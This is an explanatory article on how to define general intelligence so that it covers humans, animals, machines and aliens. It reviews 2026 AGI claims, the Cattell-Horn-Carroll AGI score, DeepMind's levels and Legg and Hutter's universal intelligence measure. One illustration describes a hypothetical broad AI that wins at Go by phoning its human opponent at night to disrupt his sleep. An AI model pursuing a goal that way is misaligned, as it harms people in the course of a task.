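# Defining general intelligence without species-specific traits

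## What it means for kinds of intelligence to fall under one definition

General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn and solve problems across many different areas, including areas that neither instinct nor programming has prepared the learner for. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define it with only one undisputed example, human beings, so it is hard to tell which features belong to intelligence and which belong only to humans. Anyone who wants one definition to cover people, octopuses, computer programs and whatever may live on other planets has to find a way to separate the two kinds of features.

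In September 2026, the lack of an agreed definition became a public issue in an argument over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with general intelligence. On 3 September, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). Days later, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further, as Eric Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Neither man gave a definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that people have their own definitions. He came closest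 to defining it when he described a system that can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, but that description doesn't specify how much or how well the system must learn.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, responded by comparing Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) shows that no test is generally accepted and that the verdict on Astra depends on which one a reader picks. For someone who takes humanlike conversation as the mark of general intelligence, as in Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, the evidence comes from earlier GPT models. Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer use, and readers must judge whether that is enough. On the unfamiliar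 interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, it scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on whether the set-up preserved its reasoning between requests. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed ten quite different tasks and required success on eight. Nobody had run some of the other proposed tests on Astra.

Outside observers split along similar lines. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that he would be amazed if Astra matched "all human cognitive capabilities" and expected it to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago, when models acquired language. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, is waiting for a system that has read far less than people have and learns much better. Both spoke to George Musser for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. These three could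 agree on all of Astra's scores and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they define AGI differently.

### Two readings of "general intelligence"

Part of the trouble is that the word "general" is ambiguous. A general account of hospitals covers every kind of hospital, including eye hospitals and maternity hospitals, but a general hospital is one kind of hospital, which treats many conditions. Similarly, "general intelligence" can mean *intelligence in general*, the concept that covers every kind of intelligence, including narrow kinds. It can also mean *broad intelligence*, one kind of intelligence that can handle a wider range of things than the others.

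Writers switch between related senses without noticing. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in *Nature* that generally intelligent machines already exist, a claim that philosophers discussed in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objected that they shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The shift matters because "artificial general intelligence" often implies a comparison with human performance, which "general intelligence" need not include.

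Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, many about AI safety, had an entry called *general intelligence* on the broad kind of intelligence. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. A person who has seen both can conceive of a huge dam strengthened on the inside with honeycomb cells, which neither animal would ever make. The article's hypothesis is that something present in human brains but absent from chimpanzee brains lets humans learn many domains that evolution never built into them, such as special relativity and skyscrapers. Bees and beavers may well have some degree of intelligence, but they do not have the broad kind.

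A broad intelligence can still have limits. Humans learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively the easier problem, and perhaps no mind that fits inside the physical universe could reverse a secure cryptographic hash (a scrambling function that is easy to compute but very hard to undo). The Arbital article treats breadth as relative: humans can handle a wider range of problems than chimpanzees, and something else might handle a wider range than humans.

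The same article also describes the capacity in slightly more theoretical terms, as learning to model many domains and planning within and across them. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, steers the board towards a win only through legal moves. A broad intelligence with the same goal might learn that its opponent is human, that humans need sleep and that telephones wake them, and then call Lee in the middle of the night to disrupt his sleep.

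Is a capacity like that one thing, or a long list of skills under one name? The article leans towards one thing. Humans are better than other primates at shipbuilding, smithing and spear-fighting all at once, without a separate instinct for any of them, so these tasks probably share some underlying mental work that their surfaces hide. This is a hypothesis about where breadth comes from, and a definition of breadth can do without it. (The g factor, the single statistical factor behind people's scores on different mental tests, is a separate matter again. It concerns differences among humans, and the Arbital article is after the difference between humans and chimpanzees.)

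The range of an intelligence is different from its level. Pocket calculators, as Musser observes, are superhuman but narrow. The Arbital article argues that a mind could also be broad but below human level. Human minds have a good deal of special equipment for walking, throwing stones and outwitting one another. A mind without that equipment might still learn a very wide range of subjects, yet perform worse than humans overall. It would be a weaker sort of broad mind that nobody had met before, rather than something like a disabled human. "Broad intelligence" and "human-level intelligence" are therefore different concepts, even if humans happen to have both. The argument establishes only that a mind could in theory have one without the other, and the article leaves open whether this happens in practice. It already has if Agüera y Arcas is right that the first large language models were general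 but barely articulate.

### General concept and distinguishing condition

Broad intelligence falls under intelligence in general, and human, machine and alien versions of broad intelligence would fall under broad intelligence. The oldest recipe for writing such definitions goes back to Aristotle. One names a general concept (the genus) and adds a distinguishing condition (the differentia). A car is a vehicle that has its own engine, runs on roads and carries a few passengers. "Vehicle" is the general concept, and the rest separates cars from trains and bicycles. With G for the general concept, D for the distinguishing condition and N for the narrower kind:

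N(x) if and only if G(x) and D(x).

Everything that is N is then automatically G. That relation between two definitions is what "nesting" means here.

The formula guarantees nesting even when G is poorly chosen. Someone who has seen only cars might define a vehicle as an engine-driven thing on four wheels that carries people. Cars nest under this definition, but sledges, sailing boats and bicycles do not, and adding conditions cannot bring them in because it can only shrink the class of things that meet the definition. One fix is to move the wheels and the engine from the definition of "vehicle" to that of "car", leaving something like "a thing for carrying people or goods from place to place". Another is to keep the number of wheels as a variable, which is four for most cars, two for a bicycle and none for a sledge.

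A kind of intelligence could lack a trait specific to one species, just as a kind of vehicle could lack four wheels. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that Chen and his co-authors take a similar view in their commentary. They consider humans paradigm examples of general intelligence but many qualities of human cognition inessential to it.

### Carnap's criteria and the nesting conditions

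"Intelligence" has a less settled meaning than "vehicle", so a definition of it must both report how people use the word and replace that usage with something more precise. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement an explication, and in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he gave four criteria for a good one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to serve in most cases where people used the old one. The rules for its use should be exact. It should be fruitful, meaning that it helps people state many general laws or theorems. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

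Carnap's example was the word "fish", which once covered almost any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales, because far more general statements hold for the narrower group than for all animals that live in water. The new concept is somewhat less similar to the everyday one but much more fruitful, and Carnap thought the change worthwhile. By the same reasoning, a definition of intelligence may depart from ordinary usage in doubtful cases, such as calculators, if it is fruitful enough to justify doing so.

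These criteria apply to any concept and do not mention kinds, so a definition of intelligence could meet them fairly well and still exclude octopuses. The four nesting conditions below address that gap. They are a working statement written for this reference, and nobody in the literature has proposed them as a standard.

1. The definition includes every kind: human, animal, machine and possible alien.
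2. It contains no species-specific trait.
3. It excludes something.
4. It yields each narrower kind when one adds conditions or fixes values.

For a definition of broad intelligence, "every kind" means every broad kind, whoever or whatever has it.

Without the ban on species-specific traits, a definition could include every known kind of intelligence by listing them, as in "thinks like a human, or like an octopus, or like a computer", but it would fail when a new kind was found. The definition must also exclude something, because one that everything satisfies would include every kind of intelligence too. The fourth condition needs a further restriction, because "human intelligence is intelligence that a human has" technically satisfies it but is uninformative. The additions should describe the intelligence itself, such as how wide its range is, which senses it works through, or what it has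 built in before it begins to learn.

### A human-based definition under the four conditions

People often define AGI as a machine that can do everything humans do, as Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. We can adapt this into a candidate for a general definition, under which any being, machine or not, is generally intelligent if it can do almost every cognitive task a human can.

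An octopus can learn to open a jar, but it cannot read, do sums or follow a story, so it falls far short of the candidate definition. If the definition is meant to cover intelligence in general, it wrongly excludes the octopus. If it is meant to cover only broad intelligence, a defender can answer that octopuses are clever within a narrow range and should be excluded, so the octopus alone does not settle whether the definition is too narrow.

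Suppose an alien species has physics, medicine and law, and picks up new subjects as readily as people do, but cannot interpret images. If general intelligence means being able to do almost all the tasks humans do, the word "almost" seems meant to allow for one missing skill like this. But the definition counts tasks, and the alien fails at reading a map, recognising a face, following a film and checking an X-ray, which are all separate tasks. How badly it does depends on how finely one divides the list, and it gets no credit for anything it can do that humans cannot. A person blind from birth fails many of the same tasks, yet nobody concludes that such a person lacks general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reaches a similar view about machines, arguing that particular errors do not on their own show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and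 that an excellent result on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not show breadth.

The candidate definition includes a species-specific trait, the human repertoire of tasks, so it can exclude a being that should count as intelligent. It does rule out thermostats and chess programs, but it cannot cover the intelligence of an octopus or an alien, just as a definition of "vehicle" as "four wheels and an engine" would not cover a sledge. A defender might be right that the human repertoire is only a convenient sample of a wide range of tasks, but then the definition should specify that range, and the human repertoire should be used to test for intelligence.

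### Chauvinism, liberalism and the place of tests

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block discussed two opposite ways a theory of mental states can go wrong. Chauvinism denies mental properties to things that have them, and liberalism ascribes them to things that lack them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual example of chauvinism, the thesis that each type of mental state is a particular type of neural state. This seems to imply that no creature with a brain unlike ours can share our beliefs or desires, however similar its behaviour and internal organisation. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, had accused behaviourists of liberalism. Block replied that functionalism is guilty of it too. He imagined the people of China signalling to one another so as to reproduce the organisation of a single brain, and questioned whether the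 nation as a whole would then feel pain.

Block applied the terms "chauvinist" and "liberal" to theories of mental states such as pain, but they also fit definitions of intelligence fairly well. The definition based on human tasks is chauvinist because it excludes the octopus and the alien. A definition broad enough to include both, such as "responds to its surroundings in ways that serve its goals", may also include a thermostat, which would make it too liberal. Calling a definition chauvinist assumes that something it excludes is intelligent, and with machines that is usually the point in dispute. The charge is strongest when both sides already agree that the excluded case is intelligent, as with a person blind from birth.

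A species-specific trait doesn't belong in a definition of intelligence, but it may be harmless in a test. A mercury thermometer measures temperature, though the definition of temperature doesn't mention mercury, and things too cold for the thermometer still have a temperature even though mercury freezes at about −39 °C. Similarly, a conversation in English can be good evidence that a machine is intelligent, but an octopus's failure to converse is not evidence about whether the octopus is intelligent.

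Turing treated success in his imitation game as evidence that a machine thinks, but he did not treat failure as evidence that it doesn't. In his 1950 paper he raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a human does. He thought this a strong objection, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if some machine could play the game well. Brockman, in the Stratechery interview, retells the same paper as an "operational definition", on which a machine is intelligent if people cannot tell it from a human in conversation. If that is the whole definition, then intelligence requires sounding human, and an alien that doesn't sound human is not intelligent.

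## Human cognition as the standard

Counting human tasks, as the candidate definition above does, is a crude way to use humans as a standard. A more careful way is to identify the mental abilities behind those tasks and compare a machine with people on each one.

The case for using human cognition as the standard is quite strong. Humans are the only beings that everyone agrees are generally intelligent, although how much we can learn from one example is a separate problem. Psychologists have spent about a century testing human abilities and working out how they relate to one another, so anyone who starts from humans already has many tests and a good idea of how ordinary people do on them. The standard list of human abilities also predates language models, so nobody designed it with one in mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sets out a framework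 for judging claims that AGI has arrived. One way for a definition to meet the framework's criterion of generality is to fix a broad set of domains before anyone sees how a system performs, because otherwise a company can pick the tasks its model happens to be good at.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and the AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal of this kind. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in versatility (how many kinds of thing it can do) and proficiency (how well it does them). It bases its measurements on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the dominant classification of human mental abilities.

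The map comes from factor analysis. Researchers give many different tests to many people and look for groups of tests on which the same people do well. If people who are good at remembering word pairs also tend to be good at remembering stories and faces, the researchers infer that one broad memory ability underlies all three. The model has three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities (such as induction and spatial scanning) at the bottom, fewer broad abilities above them, and the g factor at the top. By the 2000s, almost all the major clinical intelligence tests had moved towards this model.

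Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10% each, and count a system that scores 100% as an AGI. The equal weights reward breadth and reflect uncertainty about whether the abilities that matter most in people also matter most in machines. For instance, how well people reason about unfamiliar problems predicts how well they do on other tests, but this may not be true of AI.

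Many of the tests are also taken by people. A model earns full marks for science by getting the top grade in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) on the Advanced Placement exams that American high school students take. To test long-term memory, a tester might give the model a 3,000-word story, followed by 48 hours' worth of other experiences, then ask about the plot in a new session with search tools switched off.

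| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

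In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only these two models. A month later, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-5's domain scores to represent frontier AI. Nobody appears to have published a score for Astra or any other 2026 model. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but without newer scores it is hard to say whether they were right.

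### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

A simple total lets a strong domain compensate for a weak one. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves give the example of a system with 90% overall and nothing for long-term memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores and not only the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the total instead, replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages:

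A(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. At p = 0, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the formula's limit as p approaches 0. The lower p is, the more weak domains pull the result down. If there were only two domains, a system with scores of 90 and 10 would have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18, while a system with 50 in both would get 50 each time. The final score is the average of A(p) over p from −1 to 1, with any domain score of zero replaced by a tiny positive number.

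On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total. Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5 would have scored far higher on some other benchmark. The argument from bottlenecks is more persuasive. A system that reasons brilliantly but remembers nothing will get stuck on any problem that takes weeks.

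The formula works on any list of scores, and Fourati also applies it to 17 ordinary AI benchmarks. The human traits come from the list of domains, so balance could belong in a general definition of broad intelligence.

### Human percentiles

Researchers at Google DeepMind have mostly measured AI against human performance. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system's performance separately from its generality, and considers what the system can do rather than how it does it. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise the levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a "Competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The general systems of around 2024 were only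 "Emerging". AlphaGo reaches the "Virtuoso" level, but as a narrow system.

This scheme separates level from range, which a single total cannot do. However, it grades level finely but classes range only as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their alternative, which has five levels of generality based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

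A percentile also depends on the people in the comparison. If schools improved and the median adult got better at most tasks, a machine could drop from Competent to Emerging without changing. That is fine for comparing machines with people, but it would be strange in a definition of general intelligence, since an alien's intelligence surely doesn't depend on the quality of human schools.

DeepMind followed this in March 2026 with a taxonomy of abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two more that combine these, problem solving and social cognition. The paper proposes comparing each system with a representative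 sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and reporting a percentile for each of the ten faculties instead of one overall score.

This taxonomy is less tied to human details than the ten-domain score. Burnell and colleagues allow that a system may not need every sense, and they accept mastery of any one language. They measure response speed but keep it off the list of faculties, partly because it depends on hardware. They also expect some parts of human cognition to be irrelevant to machines, and note that machines already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving through lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The taxonomy is still a plan, and its published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a hackathon to build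 the missing tests.

### Which of the ten domains any intelligence would need

A broadly intelligent being with nothing else in common with humans would almost certainly need to reason on the spot, hold information in mind while it works, store what it learns and retrieve it accurately. These four domains make up 40% of the Hendrycks score, but even they include details specific to humans. The retrieval tests include listing English palindromes within a time limit, and 2% of the total score is for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, which a solitary creature might never need.

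The other six domains are more doubtful:

- **General knowledge.** Any intelligence has to know something about its world, but the tests here cover US history and recognising "White Christmas" from its first 18 seconds.
- **Mathematics.** This is perhaps the most universal subject on the list. Still, people lived without calculus for nearly all of human history and were no less intelligent for it.
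- **Reading and writing.** The same goes for writing, and English usage alone is worth 3%.
- **Visual and auditory processing.** A being needs some way to take in information, but it doesn't have to be sight or hearing. Phonetic coding, the ability to hear and manipulate speech sounds, is useful only to creatures that talk.
- **Speed.** A model gets these marks if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, in reaction time among other things. A being that thinks slowly and lives for ten thousand years would fail, though it might learn physics perfectly well.

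Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or actuators. That is a good reason, but it seems to apply equally to the quality and responsiveness of a system's voice, which they weight at 3%. They give another 3% to generating images and short videos, but acknowledge that people often need tools to produce a complicated image, so the list doesn't purely describe human abilities.

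Removing the species-specific traits from the standard would have lowered the scores of both GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 earned 42 of the 60 points in the six domains that may be human-specific, but only 15 of the 40 points in the four that any intelligence would need. GPT-4 earned 21 and 6. Both models learned largely from human writing, and both did better in the more human-specific domains.

### The highest score a deaf adult can get

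A deaf adult who signs, does not speak and is excellent at everything else can score at most 87%. This person loses 10% for auditory processing and another 3% in the working memory domain, which includes 2% for remembering sounds and 1% for a test that requires tracking sights and sounds together.

A being with neither hearing nor writing can score at most 73%, however well it reasons. It loses 20% for the auditory domain and the reading and writing domain, 3% for memory tests that need hearing, 2% for remembering text, and 1% each for reading and writing speed. The alien scientists of the previous section, who cannot interpret images, could score at most 83%. They would lose 10% for the visual domain, 4% for visual working memory, 2% for the visual half of the induction tests, and 1% for the sights-and-sounds test.

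A system with no on-the-spot reasoning could also score up to 90%, the same as the deaf adult. The two losses count equally in the total, although the deaf adult can go on to learn law or chemistry and the system cannot solve any new problem. Fourati's measure makes this worse, because it would give a little under 40% both to a deaf adult with full marks in the other nine domains and to the system that cannot reason. Penalising gaps makes sense only for abilities that a being needs.

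### Human-level AI and the word "general"

Hendrycks and colleagues can reply to much of this that their definition is about human-level AI. Such a definition can mention human abilities, just as a definition of "car" can mention roads. This answers the complaint about octopuses and aliens. In the earlier formula, the human abilities belong to the distinguishing condition, and someone else has to supply the general concept. Hendrycks and colleagues also concede that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral, and that other weights could be reasonable.

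A deaf history professor obviously has the intelligence of a well-educated adult and so meets the one-sentence definition, but can get at most 87% on the ten-domain score. The definition could be right and the score too strict. If so, the remedy is to test each system through whatever senses and language it has, roughly as Burnell and colleagues suggest.

A human-level AI could be called "general" in the limited sense that it covers the range of things people do, much as a general hospital is general even though it can't treat a horse. But "general" is then short for "general by human standards", and "humans are generally intelligent" becomes true more or less by definition. This is close to the circularity that critics allege in human-based definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues also call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". Since an example belongs to some wider kind,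 even they seem to have a broader concept in mind than the one they define. Psychologists use "general intelligence" differently, to mean the g factor, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as surprising that the AGI debate has largely ignored their definition.

"Human-level" is also imprecise on its own. Aguilera Briones argues that nobody can score a claim like "better than a human" until someone has specified a reference class, meaning which humans and at what. The median adult, the well-educated adult, the expert in a field and the whole human population all give different thresholds. One proposal in this section uses well-educated adults, another uses skilled adults and a third uses people who finished secondary school.

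The human comparison group changes even within the Hendrycks score. The speed tests use the average well-educated adult as the standard, while full marks on Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, require a score at the 90th percentile of a human population. A total of 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain, which few graduates have. Jolakoski and colleagues had a related problem when they combined GPT-5's domain scores and human abilities in one model. In the machine scores, 100 represents a well-educated adult, while on the IQ-style human scale it represents the population average. They list this mismatch as a limitation.

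Aguilera Briones applied the framework to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions that count performance on a chosen set of tasks. It failed under the Cattell-Horn-Carroll score, DeepMind's levels and definitions based on learning new skills. The claim sounds strong because it takes the phrase "well-educated adult" from a demanding definition but applies an easy test. One person selected and scored all the definitions, so other raters might disagree on details, and newer models could change the verdicts.

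The standard that a definition must declare does not have to be human. Every definition that Aguilera Briones scored compares machines with people, but under the framework an absolute threshold of capability or a formal property would be equally acceptable if stated precisely enough to test.

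## Success across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposed a formal standard of this kind. Their measure gives any system that can act a score between 0 and 1, and the formula doesn't mention human abilities or performance. They left humans out for practical reasons. Psychologists can write separate intelligence tests for children and adults, but separate tests don't help compare a robot, a dog and a fly, which differ in senses, speed and surroundings. Human-based tests also date quickly. Memory and arithmetic tasks once seemed to be hallmarks of intelligence but are now trivial for machines. A shorter first version, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), called for a concept of intelligence that doesn't depend on particular senses, environments, goals or hardware.

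Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and looked for what they had in common. Nearly all describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Many mention success, which implies a goal, although the goal could be anything from good grades to a career in basketball. Many also stress learning and adapting, which implies that the individual doesn't fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features and informally described intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts.

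Legg and Hutter leave reasoning, planning and memory out of this definition. They treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and they allow that another being could produce the same effect with capacities that humans lack.

### The formula, term by term

At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. The setup uses rewards because people can train dogs and most machines with them but can't explain a task to either. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives the example of a chimpanzee with three buttons. A ball appears in one of three cells, and the chimpanzee gets a banana if it presses the matching button. The rule for giving bananas is part of the environment, so a description of the environment includes the goal.

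In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. One head is the best guess if the coins are fair. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change its guess. The formula measures this kind of success in environments the agent has to work out for itself.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of an agent π in an environment μ. The total reward in any environment is at most 1. This limit keeps the sum finite, while the timing of rewards can still differ between environments.

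Legg and Hutter define "a wide range of environments" as every environment whose behaviour a computer program could generate, including environments with random events. They argue that no known law of physics puts the real world outside this set, and that if such a law were found, a computable approximation would still be very accurate.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, for k from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which would be marked wrong. Weighting environments by simplicity similarly rewards agents, on average, for choosing the simpler explanation.

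The simplicity of an environment depends on K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The program has to run on some particular computer, called the reference machine, which must be universal, meaning that it can run any computation given the right program. Each extra bit halves the weight. The full measure, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence, is

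Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments that respect the limit on rewards.

An environment can be complex but easy, for example if it has an intricate structure but gives full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor concerns how simple an explanation of the world is, whether or not the agent needs the whole explanation to succeed.

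### Different minds as different reward profiles

The values of V for one agent form a profile of how well it does in each environment. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would have a profile with one high peak and very little elsewhere. Chess is a fairly complex environment, so the peak has little weight. A very basic learner, which only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, would get a little reward almost everywhere and a higher total than Deep Blue. Its score should go up if it can remember two steps instead of one, and again if it can give up a small reward now for a larger one on the next step. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer could run, has the highest score. It considers every possible environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

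Humans should do well in very simple environments, but Legg and Hutter didn't know how they would do in complex ones. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning programs. Rats are specialised too, and learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by other senses. An observation in the formula is only a symbol, with no smell or colour, but anyone testing a real rat has to present that symbol through one of the rat's senses, and the choice will affect how well the rat does in different environments. The tester also has to find a reward that the rat wants.

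The measure does well on the fourth nesting condition because one can define narrower abilities by restricting the set of environments without changing the rest of the formula. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that if the agent's actions affect its rewards but not what it observes next, the test measures sequence prediction but not planning. Restricting the set to mazes or board games would pick out other abilities. Exclusion is less straightforward because the formula gives every agent, even a thermostat, a degree of intelligence and contains no threshold.

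### Two agents in three environments

To see how the weights work, suppose that three environments have shortest programs of one, two and three bits. Agent A is excellent in the simplest environment and poor in the others, while agent B is fairly good in all three.

| Environment | Weight | A earns | B earns | Reversed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1/8 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/4 |
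| Third | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 | 1/2 |

With the original weights, A scores 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.55. B scores 0.6 × 7/8 = 0.525. A comes out slightly ahead, although most people would probably call B the broader intelligence. As with the ten-domain score, one strength can make up for several weaknesses. (The remaining environments could still reverse the order. Their weights add up to at most 1/8, but A's lead is only 0.025.)

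Another reference machine might have a short program for the third environment and a long one for the first. With the weights reversed and both agents unchanged, A's score falls to 1/8 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.175, and B's stays at 0.525.

A well-known theorem seems to limit this problem. Given a translator, any universal machine can run another machine's programs, so changing the machine can change K by at most the length of the translator. But the weights are powers of two, so a small change in K can make a large difference. The reversal in the table occurs even though no environment's K changes by more than two bits. A 20-bit translator would allow a weight to change by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter knew that the order of agents could depend on the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

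### Leike and Hutter's result

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is no such protection in general. For any agent that doesn't act at random, including AIXI, there is an environment in which the agent's first action leads to "hell", where the reward is zero forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always at its maximum. A short program can generate this environment, so the sum already includes it. One can then choose a reference machine that gives it 99.9% of the weight, because Leike and Hutter count all the programs that generate an environment, not only the shortest. With that machine, the agent scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

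The trick also works in the other direction. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes.

The choice of machine matters much less for prediction than for action. A system that predicts a sequence with a badly chosen machine makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because it keeps receiving evidence that corrects it. An agent that acts may never see that evidence. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI whose reference machine makes the agent nearly certain that departing from some routine leads to hell. As long as the routine yields reasonably high reward, the agent sticks to it and never learns that this belief is false. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore states that AIXI can have no theorem like the one for K.

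A defender can reply that these machines are rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define one by giving more probability to machines that other machines can simulate with short programs, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to accept only machines that have a short translator to and from some ordinary machine, but then somebody has to choose the ordinary machine. Requiring a short translator is also a weak safeguard, because one of the rigged machines can run any ordinary program with about ten extra bits.

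There is a little evidence on the other side. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tested several learning programs on one simple reference machine and got much the same results when they made minor changes to it. It was the first and only machine they tried, which they took as a hopeful sign that nothing about it was special. Their result shows that a sensible ranking is possible on at least one machine, but it is only one data point on whether other natural machines would produce a similar ranking.

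### Whether a species' viewpoint comes back in

Legg and Hutter write that universal intelligence is "in no way anthropocentric", but in the same list of its properties they concede that some bias remains because of the reference machine.

As Legg and Veness explain, a machine that resembles the programming language Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one that resembles Prolog would favour environments built from logical rules. One could also design a machine on which the shortest programs generate faces, gossip and spoken sentences, and humans would do very well on it. A machine with short programs for echoes and flying insects would suit bats. Both would be legitimate universal computers, and the formula provides no basis for choosing between them.

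No agent ranks above another on every machine, so we cannot avoid choosing a machine by trusting only the comparisons that hold on all of them. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. If two agents ever receive different rewards, each does better than the other in some environment, and a suitable machine can give most of the weight to either environment.

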